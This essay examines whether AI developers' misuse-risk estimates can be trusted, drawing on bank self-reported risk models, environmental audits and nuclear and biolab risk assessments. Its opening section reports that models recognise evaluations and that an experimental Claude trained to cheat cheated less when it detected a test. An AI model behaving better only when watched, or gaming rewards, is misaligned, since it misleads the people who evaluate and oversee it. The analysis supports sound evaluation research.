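A red-team result is also misleading if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts and decide which were tests. It identified 98.9–100% of the transcripts from traditional tests and wrongly labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. Obvious features such as exam-style questions made most of the tests recognisable. Replayed conversations were much harder to tell from real ones.

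A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In tests of whether it would scheme or cheat, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested in 1.2–26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Some evidence suggests that this awareness changes behaviour. According to thezvi, Anthropic trained an experimental version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat on tasks for reward, and it cheated significantly less when the setup was presented as a test for cheating.

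Suppose a model gives dangerous help 1% of the time when it doesn't detect a test, and never when it does. If it detects 99% of 3,000 red-team attempts, only the other 30 show how it would respond to real requests, and there is a 74% chance that none of them gets dangerous help. The developer would then report an upper bound of 0.1%, even though the model would give criminals dangerous help about 1% of the time.

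The 99% figure does not directly apply to misuse tests, because Williams and colleagues used tests for scheming, cheating, coding and mathematics. A request for malware may look the same whether it comes from a tester or a criminal. In its August assessment of misalignment, Anthropic does list as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

### What uplift trials measure

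A successful jailbreak matters only if the answers help the attacker, which controlled uplift trials try to measure. Anthropic's weapon-planning trial with Claude Opus 4 found an uplift ratio of about 2.5. The company's August report also cites a study of 2025 models that found an uplift of 1.42 times, according to thezvi, who isn't very worried by ratios of that size. He would worry about a tenfold acceleration, and more about AI that lets people do something they otherwise couldn't.

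The last of these is hard to express as a ratio, because the denominator is zero if nobody in the group without AI succeeds. A trial in which 0 of 30 people succeed without AI and 3 of 30 succeed with it has no finite uplift, but it would still be more alarming than a trial in which average scores doubled and nobody succeeded.

A ratio of scores is also different from a ratio of success rates. Suppose a plan has 20 essential, independent steps (an invented number), and people have a 25% chance of getting each step right without AI and a 63% chance with it. The chance of getting every step right is 0.63^20, or about 0.01%, with AI and less than one in a trillion without it. AI multiplies the chance of a perfect plan by about 100 million, but the plan will still almost certainly fail. If people could look up and correct most of their errors over several months, the same scores might imply a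 much higher chance of success.

Every participant in the Opus 4 trial made critical errors, so none produced a usable plan, and the rule of three applies as well. If none of the 30 people in a group succeeds, the upper bound on their success rate is 9.5%, which is too high to support a claim that only one amateur in a thousand would succeed.

Larger trials with practical tasks would help. GovAI's estimate of epidemic risk depends on AI adding ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who can synthesise a virus. A trial with a harmless substitute could test that directly. If the true share rose from 5% to 15%, researchers would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual significance level. By the time they had trained, supervised and scored 280 people, the developer might well have released a stronger model.

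Even this trial would leave out most of what determines the harm. The regulator would still need to know how many capable people want to cause an epidemic, whether they can get past the safeguards and obtain materials, whether the police would notice them, and how far an outbreak would spread. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review that is mostly about the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

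### Counting the attackers who were caught

Usage records, unlike red-team tests, contain real attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the operations the company disrupted over eight months. In one large operation, a group linked to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations. In another, a criminal broke into a software company and took data from roughly 200 of its customers.

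These cases establish a minimum for the amount of misuse. They also help set particular inputs to a risk model. Anthropic reports that individuals ran campaigns against many victims that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. A model built on the assumption that only large groups could run such campaigns would need to include more attackers.

But nobody can turn the cases into a rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company catches 20 groups a year seeking help with weapons. There were about 25 such groups if it notices 80% of them, but about 1,000 if it notices 2%. If the company doubled the share it notices, the count would double even if the number of attackers stayed the same. Even with a complete count, calculating a rate would also require the number of users, conversations or attempts from which the cases came.

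Of the misuse cases it caught, Anthropic published only those it considered most notable and novel, and it says they "aren't typical misuse". The PDF edition has 37 pages on cyber operations, ten on biological misuse and four on scams. Scams are presumably far more common than attempts to develop biological weapons, so the page counts don't show how often each kind of misuse occurs.

It is also difficult to decide which requests to count as misuse. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". In one case, according to the radio station WDBO, someone asked for help making a virus more harmful. Some legitimate research involves similar questions, and a count of blocked requests would include it. For example, when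 Turner, who studies biosecurity, asked AI agents to check the facts in his review, nearly every model he tried refused.

Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse cases in the September report involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This may be because their safeguards work, because fewer criminals tried the models, or because those who succeeded went unnoticed. The rule of three can't turn this zero into a bound, because the calculation requires the number of attempts and is valid only if the company would have noticed every success.

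A developer could estimate its detection rate by having red-teamers pose as attackers without warning the staff who look for misuse. If the staff caught 30 of 100 red-team groups and 20 real ones, the developer could estimate that there were about 67 real groups in total. The true number would be higher if criminals hide better than red-teamers, but the regulator would still have an estimate it could challenge.

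### Eleven months without biological classifiers

The gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 shows how badly usage records can fail. The biological classifiers were off on its contractors' platforms for eleven months. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges there in that time, an average of about 2,700 each, according to The Next Web. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

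An internal setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic's reviewers therefore received no warnings from these conversations, and their records would have shown no biological misuse on the platforms even if there had been some. The vendors that supplied the contractors, not Anthropic, were responsible for vetting them. Anthropic wrote that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the attackers in its threat model for known weapons, and that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one.

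When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

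How reassuring this is depends on how often the search would have caught a real attacker. If it caught half of all dangerous conversations, it would have missed all of five only 3% of the time. Anthropic thinks an amateur would need dozens of questions over several months, so even a mediocre search should have found a serious attempt. But if an attacker made every question look innocent, the search could have missed them all for the same reason.

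Anthropic could estimate the catch rate from its own data. The search found 378 dangerous-looking red-teaming conversations. If the company knows how many such conversations its red-teamers held on the platforms, it can calculate the share that the search missed. The Next Web's account does not include that total.

The gap was also an accidental experiment, because it gave 50,000 people access without the usual blocking. If none of them sought help with a weapon, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.006% of people over the eleven months. Among a hypothetical 100 million ordinary users, that rate would mean up to 6,000 people seeking such help. The contractors' true rate may be far lower, but they are a poor stand-in for the public because they were doing paid work for an employer who knew who they were.

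Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it raised its February rating and wrote that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It had already found another issue on the same platforms. In April 2026 an outsider told the company that a few contractors had gained unauthorised access to its models. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview, one of the most capable models, without blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic had not detected the access itself, but it contained the problem within 90 minutes of being told.

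Raising the estimate was reasonable even though the search found no attack. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.01% when the safeguards are running and 1% when they are not. (These figures are invented.) A developer that is certain its safeguards are running should file 0.01%. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that they are off somewhere that matters, it should file

0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 1% ≈ 0.06%,

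which is six times as high. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility of an undiscovered gap. Another 600,000 failed red-team attempts would hardly change it if the red-teamers attacked only the platforms where the safeguards were running.

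## What happened when banks estimated their own risk?

For nearly thirty years, large banks have been in the position that AI developers are now entering. They estimate their own risk, regulators act on the estimate, and a lower estimate saves the bank money. This is because regulators require riskier banks to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to, and capital is an expensive way to fund a bank. A bank soon learns whether it has lost money, so economists can compare its estimates with what happened next.

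### Value at risk

Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days, usually 1%. Suppose a bank's daily trading results follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of $10 million. (The bank and its figures are invented.) On a bell curve, 1% of results fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the centre, so the VaR is

2.33 × $10 million = $23.3 million.

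The bank should lose more than $23.3 million on about one trading day in a hundred. VaR gives no indication of how much more.

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) was part of an international agreement among bank supervisors that let banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital to hold for their trading. A bank multiplies its ten-day VaR, usually the one-day figure times √10, by at least three. The invented bank would need about $221 million in capital. If its model estimated the standard deviation at $8 million instead of $10 million, it would need about $177 million.

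Supervisors would have struggled to do the calculation themselves, because a large trading portfolio can contain tens of thousands of positions and depend on several thousand market factors (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001, *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*). Simple fixed charges had also encouraged banks to take risks. The older rules for loans sorted assets into a few broad categories, so a bank could earn more by choosing the riskiest loans in a category without needing extra capital (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*). Charges based on the bank's own estimates would remove that incentive, provided the estimates were accurate. From 2007, banks could use their own models for loans too, with their supervisor's approval.

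### The Basel backtest

VaR is easy to check. Each day the bank compares its result with the VaR it calculated beforehand, and counts an exception if the loss was larger. A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate 99% VaR should produce two or three exceptions. The Basel Committee sorted the yearly counts into three zones:

- Green (0 to 4 exceptions): the multiplier stays at 3.
- Yellow (5 to 9): the multiplier rises to between 3.4 and 3.85, unless the bank can show that its model is sound.
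- Red (10 or more): the multiplier rises to 4, and the supervisor investigates and may stop the bank from using the model.

Luck has a large effect on the result. The table, based on the committee's calculations, gives the chance that a bank lands in each zone.

| Share of days the VaR really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
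| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A bank whose VaR covers only 98% of days should expect twice as many exceptions as an accurate bank, but it still lands in the green zone about 44% of the time. The invented bank could lower its coverage to 98% by reporting a VaR of $20.5 million instead of $23.3 million, which would cut its required capital by 12%.

Several years of results distinguish accurate banks from inaccurate ones much better than a single year does. If the years are independent, an accurate bank has a 71% chance of three green years in a row, and a bank with 98% coverage has about an 8% chance. But a bank may change its model during those three years, in which case the early results apply to a model it no longer uses.

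The penalty is also fairly mild. Suppose a bank reports a VaR that is 20% too low. If its daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, it would have about eight exceptions a year, which would raise its multiplier to 3.75. The bank would then hold 0.8 × 3.75 = 3 times its true VaR, the same as an honest bank. The higher multiplier cancels the benefit of underreporting from then on, but the bank keeps what it saved the year before. The Basel Committee designed the increases to bring a faulty model back up to the 99% standard, so this result is roughly what it intended. The extra scrutiny is probably a stronger deterrent, because a bank in the yellow zone has to prove that its model works.

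### Banks that ran short of capital

In *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. An accurate bank should have about 0.63 exceptions a quarter however much risk it takes, because riskier trades should also raise its VaR. These banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter.

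The banks' VaRs were too high in quiet years and much too low during the financial crisis. The banks had 0.09 exceptions a quarter in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. The overall average looks like good calibration because these opposite errors offset each other.

To test whether incentives played a part, Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and adjusted for conditions that affected every bank in the same quarter. When a bank began a quarter with equity (shareholders' capital as a share of assets) one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter, which they estimate corresponds to a VaR about 20% too low. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same fall in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

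Begley and colleagues tested whether the banks that lost capital simply had worse models by looking at banks near the edge of the yellow zone. A bank with four or more exceptions in the past three quarters would probably end up in yellow anyway, so it had less reason to be careful. Banks with four to eight exceptions averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. The gap was almost as large when they compared only banks with two to seven past exceptions, whose models were presumably more alike.

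I would be wrong to treat that comparison as decisive,

 because the group close to yellow contained only 24 observations, and a model that has just failed several times may well keep failing. The link with equity rests on far more data.

### Two estimates for the same borrower

After 2007, German supervisors approved the largest banks' loan models one portfolio at a time, which created something close to an experiment. For several years, one bank's estimate of a company's chance of default within a year could affect how much capital that bank had to hold, while another bank's estimate for the same company did not.

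Behn and colleagues compared risk estimates for the same company in the same year across the 45 German banks that adopted the models. The estimates were 22–29% lower when they determined how much capital the bank had to hold. For a typical loan, that reduced the required capital by 12.5–17.5%. The banks' overall loan books from 2008 to 2012 show the same pattern.

| | Estimate set the bank's capital | Estimate did not yet set it |
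|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual yearly default rate | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks charged more interest on the loans they had described as safer, which suggests that people at the banks knew the true risk. If capital requirements had been based on actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

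Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new system, so the findings do not mean that staff went through the files lowering numbers. But in 2009, banks underestimated the default risk of loans made in the year after the reform by about 0.8 percentage points more than that of loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues say their findings are not about outright fraud and compare them to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for a particular result. A model that predicted defaults accurately before 2007 could become a poor guide once it influenced which loans the bank made. An AI benchmark that predicts misuse fairly well today could become less reliable in the same way if regulators based decisions on it.

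Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar bias in the United States. They compared different banks' estimates of the same borrower's chance of default at the same time, using large loans that several banks share. Fifteen banks reported estimates between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loan, and another's were 69% above it.

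Banks with less capital tended to estimate a lower chance that borrowers would default. When a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimate tended to be 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the estimates of low-capital and high-capital banks differed by up to about one percentage point, which could change the risk-weighted assets that determine required capital by as much as a third. The link was weaker for publicly traded borrowers, where outsiders have more information and the bank has less discretion.

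This comparison reveals disagreement rather than error, because the median bank may itself be wrong. Banks can also disagree for innocent reasons. A Federal Reserve analysis of nine banks found large differences in their default estimates, but only a few banks were consistently above or consistently below the median. Plosser and Santos's results raise suspicion about the banks because the differences were linked to capital, and because the estimates of banks with low capital explained less of the interest they charged. Those banks seem to have set their interest rates using information that they left out of their reports.

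### Banks that overstated their risk

Other studies found the opposite bias, with banks overstating their risk. Berkowitz and O'Brien examined daily results from six large American banks between January 1998 and March 2000. Losses exceeded VaR on less than 0.5% of days, and four banks reported VaRs from 1.6 to more than 3 times as large as they should have been. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) found that losses at Canada's six largest banks exceeded VaR on two of 7,354 trading days, whereas accurate VaRs would have been exceeded on about 74.

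Part of the explanation is that VaR covers changes in the value of what the bank holds, but many banks compared it with profits that also included customers' fees. If the invented bank lost $25 million on its positions and earned $3 million in fees, it would report a loss of $22 million and no exception. Including fees can make a sound model look too cautious, but Frésard and Pérignon (2010) show that it can also let a faulty model pass the backtest. American banks have had to exclude these fees from the test since 2013.

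The supervisors' penalties probably contributed as well. In his comments on the American study, Manganelli (2001) of the European Central Bank suggested that the penalties were asymmetric. A bank with too many exceptions faces a higher multiplier and an investigation, while a bank with too few only holds more capital than it needs. The same rules can produce both biases, depending on how much capital a bank has. When capital is plentiful, the bank can overstate risk at little expense to avoid trouble with the supervisor. When capital is scarce, it saves more by understating risk, and any penalty comes later.

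Banks can also misestimate their risk without doing so strategically, if their models adjust slowly. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) studied five large American banks before and during the financial crisis. The banks calculated VaR from between one and five years of past market data, so their estimates adjusted slowly when markets became more volatile. Before the crisis, typical VaRs were about twice as high as they should have been. During it, losses exceeded VaR on 2.7–4% of days at three banks, 5% at another and 10% at the last, which is equivalent to 25 exceptions a year and far into the red zone.

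Slow models explain much of the change from caution to error, but they do not easily explain why two German banks gave different estimates for the same company depending on whether the estimate counted. Slow models and incentives both seem to play a part, and a regulator who sees a low estimate usually can't tell which one produced it.

The Canadian banks' estimates also stopped overstating risk during the crisis. Chen and Zheng (2010), in *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks*, counted 47 exceptions in 4,340 days at five banks, close to the 43 expected. A regulator who had relaxed the rules to correct for the earlier overstatement would have removed a safety margin just before the banks needed it.

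### JPMorgan's new model

In early 2012 the American bank JPMorgan Chase changed the VaR model for a portfolio of complex credit investments. Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) reports that the new model produced a much lower VaR, and that the bank went back to the old model after the portfolio's trades went wrong. The trades, known as the "London Whale" trades, lost about $6.2 billion.

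The bank implied that the model had contained a serious mistake. Naked Capitalism, a finance blog very hostile to the bank, assumed that managers had known a lower VaR would let the traders take bigger risks. A US Senate investigation described wider misconduct. According to the Los Angeles Times (2013), its report said the bank had tried to hide the losses from regulators and the public. It also criticised the bank's federal regulator for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades.

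Changing models is dangerous even if everyone acts in good faith. If a new model halves the VaR of an unchanged portfolio, traders can double their positions without exceeding their limit. If the old model was right and daily results follow a bell curve, losses would exceed the new VaR on about 12% of days, and the bank would reach ten exceptions in about four months. The backtest would catch the error, but traders could have built up very large positions by then. A supervisor who required the bank to report both models' figures would see the drop on the first day.

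### Floors, trading desks and operational risk

In 2017, bank supervisors agreed on an output floor, which limits how much a bank can lower its required capital by using its own models. Required capital depends on the bank's risk-weighted assets, which the bank must also calculate with a standard formula. The total it uses cannot be lower than 72.5% of the formula's result. If the formula gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion, and reporting even less risk would not reduce its required capital.

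The floor prevents extreme understatement of risk but still allows a good deal of it. In the German data, the average risk weight was 49.0% for loans under the banks' own models, about 80% of the 61.6% average for their other loans. If the two groups of loans were otherwise comparable, a 72.5% floor would not have affected the average bank, despite the €34.7 billion shortfall. A floor can also penalise a bank whose loans really are safe, and an AI regulator would need a standard estimate to set one.

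Supervisors have also made the backtest more detailed. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* covers tests of individual trading desks, and a desk that fails has to use the standard formula. This makes it harder for one desk's profits to hide another's losses. The test of the whole bank still has three zones, but the multipliers now range from 1.5 to 2. They apply to a different measure, based on the average loss in the worst cases, so they do not necessarily mean less capital.

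The 2017 agreement stopped banks from using their own models to set capital for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, computer failures, lawsuits and human error. A standard formula now determines that capital. Of the risks banks hold capital against, operational risk is probably the most similar to AI misuse, because the worst losses are rare and often depend on what people decide to do. Supervisors still let banks estimate their own risks where outcomes were frequent, but not operational risk, where the largest losses were hardest to check.

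With supervisory approval, banks can still use their own estimates to determine capital for many loans. The Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026) confirms this and includes guidance on checking portfolios in which borrowers rarely default. The floor is taking effect gradually because each country has to put the agreement into law. The European Union started at 50% in 2025 and is scheduled to reach 72.5% in 2030.

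### What banks have that AI developers lack

A bank gets 250 trading results a year, while a developer that estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe gets one, so it would need 250 years to collect as many. Ten developers together could collect that many in 25 years, though their errors might coincide, as the banks' errors did in 2008.

Banks can also usually tell within a day whether a loss exceeded $23.3 million, although traders and accountants may argue about the value of an unusual investment. An AI developer can't be as sure whether misuse has occurred, because it can go unnoticed.

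Researchers could use interest rates to see what banks believed, apart from what they reported. They can't do this with most AI developers, who don't charge each customer according to the chance of misuse. If several developers estimated the same probability, though, researchers could compare their estimates, as Plosser and Santos did for banks. The baseline risk of a hospital attack would be suitable, since it doesn't depend on whose model the criminals use. But Plosser and Santos warn that formal comparisons could lead banks to report what they expect other banks to report, and developers might do the same.

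The banks' experience also shows why a good record from quiet years shouldn't be trusted. Between 2002 and 2006, the average bank in the study by Begley and colleagues had about one exception every three years, when an accurate model would have produced seven or eight. A supervisor could reasonably have concluded that the banks were too cautious. Within three years, the same group of banks was having more than twice as many exceptions as accurate models would have produced, because market conditions had changed faster than the banks' models. AI capabilities can change just as quickly, and a developer's record would contain far fewer outcomes to reveal the error.

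## Did environmental and nuclear risk estimates hold up?

Regulators also ask for risk estimates before anyone builds a mine, a high-security laboratory or a nuclear reactor. These estimates resemble misuse probabilities more than a bank's daily loss figures do. The worst outcomes are rare, and officials have to decide years before anyone can tell whether the estimate was right. The organisation that wants approval often writes the estimate or pays for it.

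### Predictions in environmental impact statements

Many countries require an environmental impact statement before they approve a large project. The statement predicts effects on water, wildlife, traffic and the like, which researchers could check later but rarely do. In *The Role of Monitoring and Auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Process*, Ahammed (2007) describes monitoring and auditing as two of the weakest parts of the process worldwide. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, a page from EIANZ, the Australian and New Zealand professional body, reports that only a handful of studies have tested the accuracy of the predictions.

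One of the larger audits, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, covers 865 predictions from 28 British projects. The researchers could test only 488 of them (56%), and judged 383 of those (79%) accurate or nearly accurate. The share for all 865 predictions could be anywhere from 44%, if every untestable prediction was wrong, to 88%, if every one was right.

An American audit of 239 forecasts from 29 environmental impact statements found few that were plainly wrong. But only 30% were clearly close to what happened, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were vague. A misuse rating of "very low" is hard to get wrong for the same reason as a forecast of "some effect on fish".

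An Australian audit examined only predictions with testable numbers. Their accuracy averaged 44%, on a scale where 100% means the prediction matched the outcome exactly. The average was 53% where the harm was no worse than predicted and 33% where it was worse, so the predictions were less accurate in the cases that mattered most to a regulator.

An AI regulator could do the first step of these audits as soon as a filing arrives, by counting how many of its claims can be tested later.

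### Deepwater Horizon

Even a good record of predicting everyday effects is little evidence of accuracy about disasters. Before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, the US Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had estimated that a large spill there would most likely be 4,600 barrels. It based the figure on typical past spills. BP, which operated the well, called a spill unlikely in its exploration plan. The government later estimated that the well released about 4.9 million barrels, more than a thousand times the agency's figure.

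The agency may have been right about the size of the *most likely* large spill. But if one large spill in a thousand is as big as Deepwater Horizon, that one releases more oil than the other 999 together, and the most likely size is a very poor guide to expected harm. The agency also based its figure on past spills that included no deepwater blowout on this scale.

BP's worst-case estimate allowed for 162,000 barrels a day, more than twice the actual flow. But the valves meant to seal the well failed, and neither BP nor the agency had a tested way to close a well 1,500 metres under water, so the oil flowed for 87 days. The severity of a harm depends on how long it continues as well as how fast it happens. A developer that estimates the damage from a cyberattack also has to assume how soon somebody will stop it.

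### A laboratory's risk falls from 70% to 0.11%

The US Department of Homeland Security produced two risk assessments of the same planned laboratory within two years, and their results differed by a factor of more than 600. The laboratory, the National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility, was to be built in cattle country in Manhattan, Kansas. It would study dangerous animal diseases, including foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people but spreads very quickly among cattle and pigs. Congress withheld construction money until the department had assessed the risk and the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, had reviewed the assessment.

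According to the National Academies, the department first planned to study little except virus escaping through the air. Before the work began, the reviewers told it to include other routes, such as contaminated objects and waste. In the assessment, published in 2010, the two most dangerous routes were contaminated objects and the airways of workers without respirators, both of which the department might have missed under its original plan.

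The department concluded that the laboratory brought "extremely low risk" compared with the risk of the virus entering the country in some other way. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) points out that the department had never estimated that other risk. The department had also failed to combine its figures across all the escape routes and the laboratory's 50-year life. The reviewers combined them and calculated a chance of nearly 70% that an escape would cause an infection outside the laboratory over the 50 years, or about 2.4% a year. The assessment put the cost of an outbreak at $9–50 billion, so its figures implied an expected cost of roughly $6–35 billion over the same period.

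The reviewers thought the true risk could be even higher. For example, the department had left out the daily washing of animal pens, which would throw virus into the air and burden the filters.

The revised assessment of 2012 put the chance of an accidental release over the same 50 years at 0.11%, or about 1 in 46,000 a year. Supporters credited changes to the design, according to an Associated Press story in KMAN's *NBAF assessment* (2012). In 2010 the reviewers had objected that the plans omitted backup air filters, partly to save money. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Design, Operations, and Response Planning* confirms that by 2012 the plans were 65% complete and had addressed the earlier design concerns. The plans also included a zone built to withstand tornado winds of up to 228 miles per hour.

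The department had also begun to assume that workers would always wear N95 respirators near infected animals. The lack of respirators had contributed about half of the original 70%, so even if this rule had worked perfectly, the risk would still have been roughly 35–45%, depending on how the two main routes combined. Most of the fall in the estimate must therefore have come from other changes.

In the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012), the reviewers accepted that the design might explain part of the fall but disputed many of the other inputs:

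- The department assumed that respirators would fail 2.5% of the time. It cited a study of workers after Hurricane Katrina, in which the failure rate was actually about 75%.
- For spills and similar accidents, it assumed a concentration of virus that was too low by at least a factor of 100.
- On at least one route, it assumed that workers would make several times fewer errors than similarly skilled workers in similar laboratories, with little justification.
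- It treated all events as independent of one another.

All four assumptions probably made the estimate too low, yet the department described its values as conservative. The respirator rule may also have been unrealistic. The National Research Council noted that foot-and-mouth laboratories elsewhere had considered such respirators and decided they were unnecessary. The reviewers suspected that the department had introduced the rule because of the 2010 result.

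They also found errors that overstated the risk. The revision estimated that earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times as likely to release virus as everyday operations, although eastern Kansas has few earthquakes. The department had used the wrong kind of ground shaking for a low building, which may have inflated the earthquake hazard by a factor of 20. It had also not allowed for the building's strength.

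These errors did not usefully cancel out, because an official who looked only at the total could miss a tenfold error in the part of the risk that the laboratory's managers could do the most to reduce. The radio station KBIA reported that the risk without earthquakes and tornadoes was 0.008%. If the true risk from everyday operations were ten times as high, the total would rise only from 0.11% to about 0.18%.

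Under the terms of their task, the reviewers could not calculate their own figure. They concluded that the revision was not good enough to judge the risk from, although they considered its methods much better than those of 2010. They also wrote that too few comparable laboratories exist to test such estimates properly.

The historical record allows a rough check. The National Academies' *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks* mentions a British outbreak in 2007 that began with a laboratory escape. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten comparable laboratories had each operated for 50 years. One escape in those 500 laboratory-years would suggest a yearly risk of about 1 in 500 per laboratory, roughly 90 times the revised figure. A better laboratory could be 90 times safer, but the department would need strong evidence for that.

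### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. No commercial plant had had such an accident, so he couldn't estimate the probability by counting past ones. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes his proposal to calculate the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures and add them up.

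His team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with a failed safety system and works back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could have caused the failure. With a failure rate for every component, the team could calculate the probability of each path to an accident.

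The study, published in 1975, estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over regulation that year, announced the study, it claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and that a person living near one had a 1 in 5 billion chance each year of being killed in a reactor accident. Hendrie (1979), the commission's chairman, later sent these comparisons to Congress along with a much more cautious statement.

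After Congressman Morris Udall wrote letters expressing misgivings about the study, especially its summary, the commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, whose members held a wide range of views on nuclear safety. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study conscientious and honest and its basic method sound. They could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that it had "greatly understated" the uncertainty.

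Their reasons apply to many misuse models too. The study had too little data for some inputs, used some incorrect statistics and dealt poorly with single causes that disable several safety systems. Lewis and colleagues also doubted its conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. But the study had often chosen cautious values and did not account for operators improvising in an emergency, as they did during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The group could not tell which errors were larger.

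In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the study's findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were. Lewis and colleagues found that the calculations were so hard to follow that outside experts could not review them properly, and that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some good criticisms of the draft.

Operating experience could do little to confirm the study's figure. American commercial plants had run for about 440 reactor-years, according to the *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie* (1979). With no meltdowns in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the meltdown rate of about 1 in 150 per reactor-year. The study's figure was more than a hundred times lower, so most of the confidence in it had to come from the model. Frank von Hippel, a member of the review group, doubted that such a model could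 justify high confidence in a figure well below the upper bound from experience.

### What the regulator withdrew

In January 1979 the commission accepted the group's findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, which Lewis considered a public statement that reactors were safe, not a summary of the study. It also said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable.

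But the commission kept the method and supported its wider use. Hendrie enclosed instructions that let staff compare designs or rank possible accidents where the data were good enough. The instructions barred staff from using the study's probabilities as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. From then on, the commission would send out the study only with the critics' report attached. An AI regulator could copy that last rule at almost no expense by requiring developers to publish outside reviews next to their ratings.

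Defenders of the study disputed part of the criticism. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compares the group's findings with earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute. It concludes that the study's average was most likely too high, by a factor of 12, and could be too low by a factor of less than 4. It also concludes that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, so both sides agreed that the study had greatly overstated its precision.

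### The accidents since

On 28 March 1979, about a month after Hendrie's testimony, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. If each reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting down per year, the chance of at least one meltdown in 440 reactor-years would be only about 2%. A defender of the estimate could reply that the reactor building held in most of the radioactive material, and that a partial meltdown isn't quite the event the study had estimated. Scoring the forecast would have required a definition, set beforehand, of whether a partial meltdown counted.

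The table compares the study's rate with the major accidents at commercial plants since 1975, using approximate figures for operating experience.

| | Reactor-years | Meltdowns expected | Meltdowns that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 |
| World | 20,000 | 1 | 5 reactors in 3 accidents |

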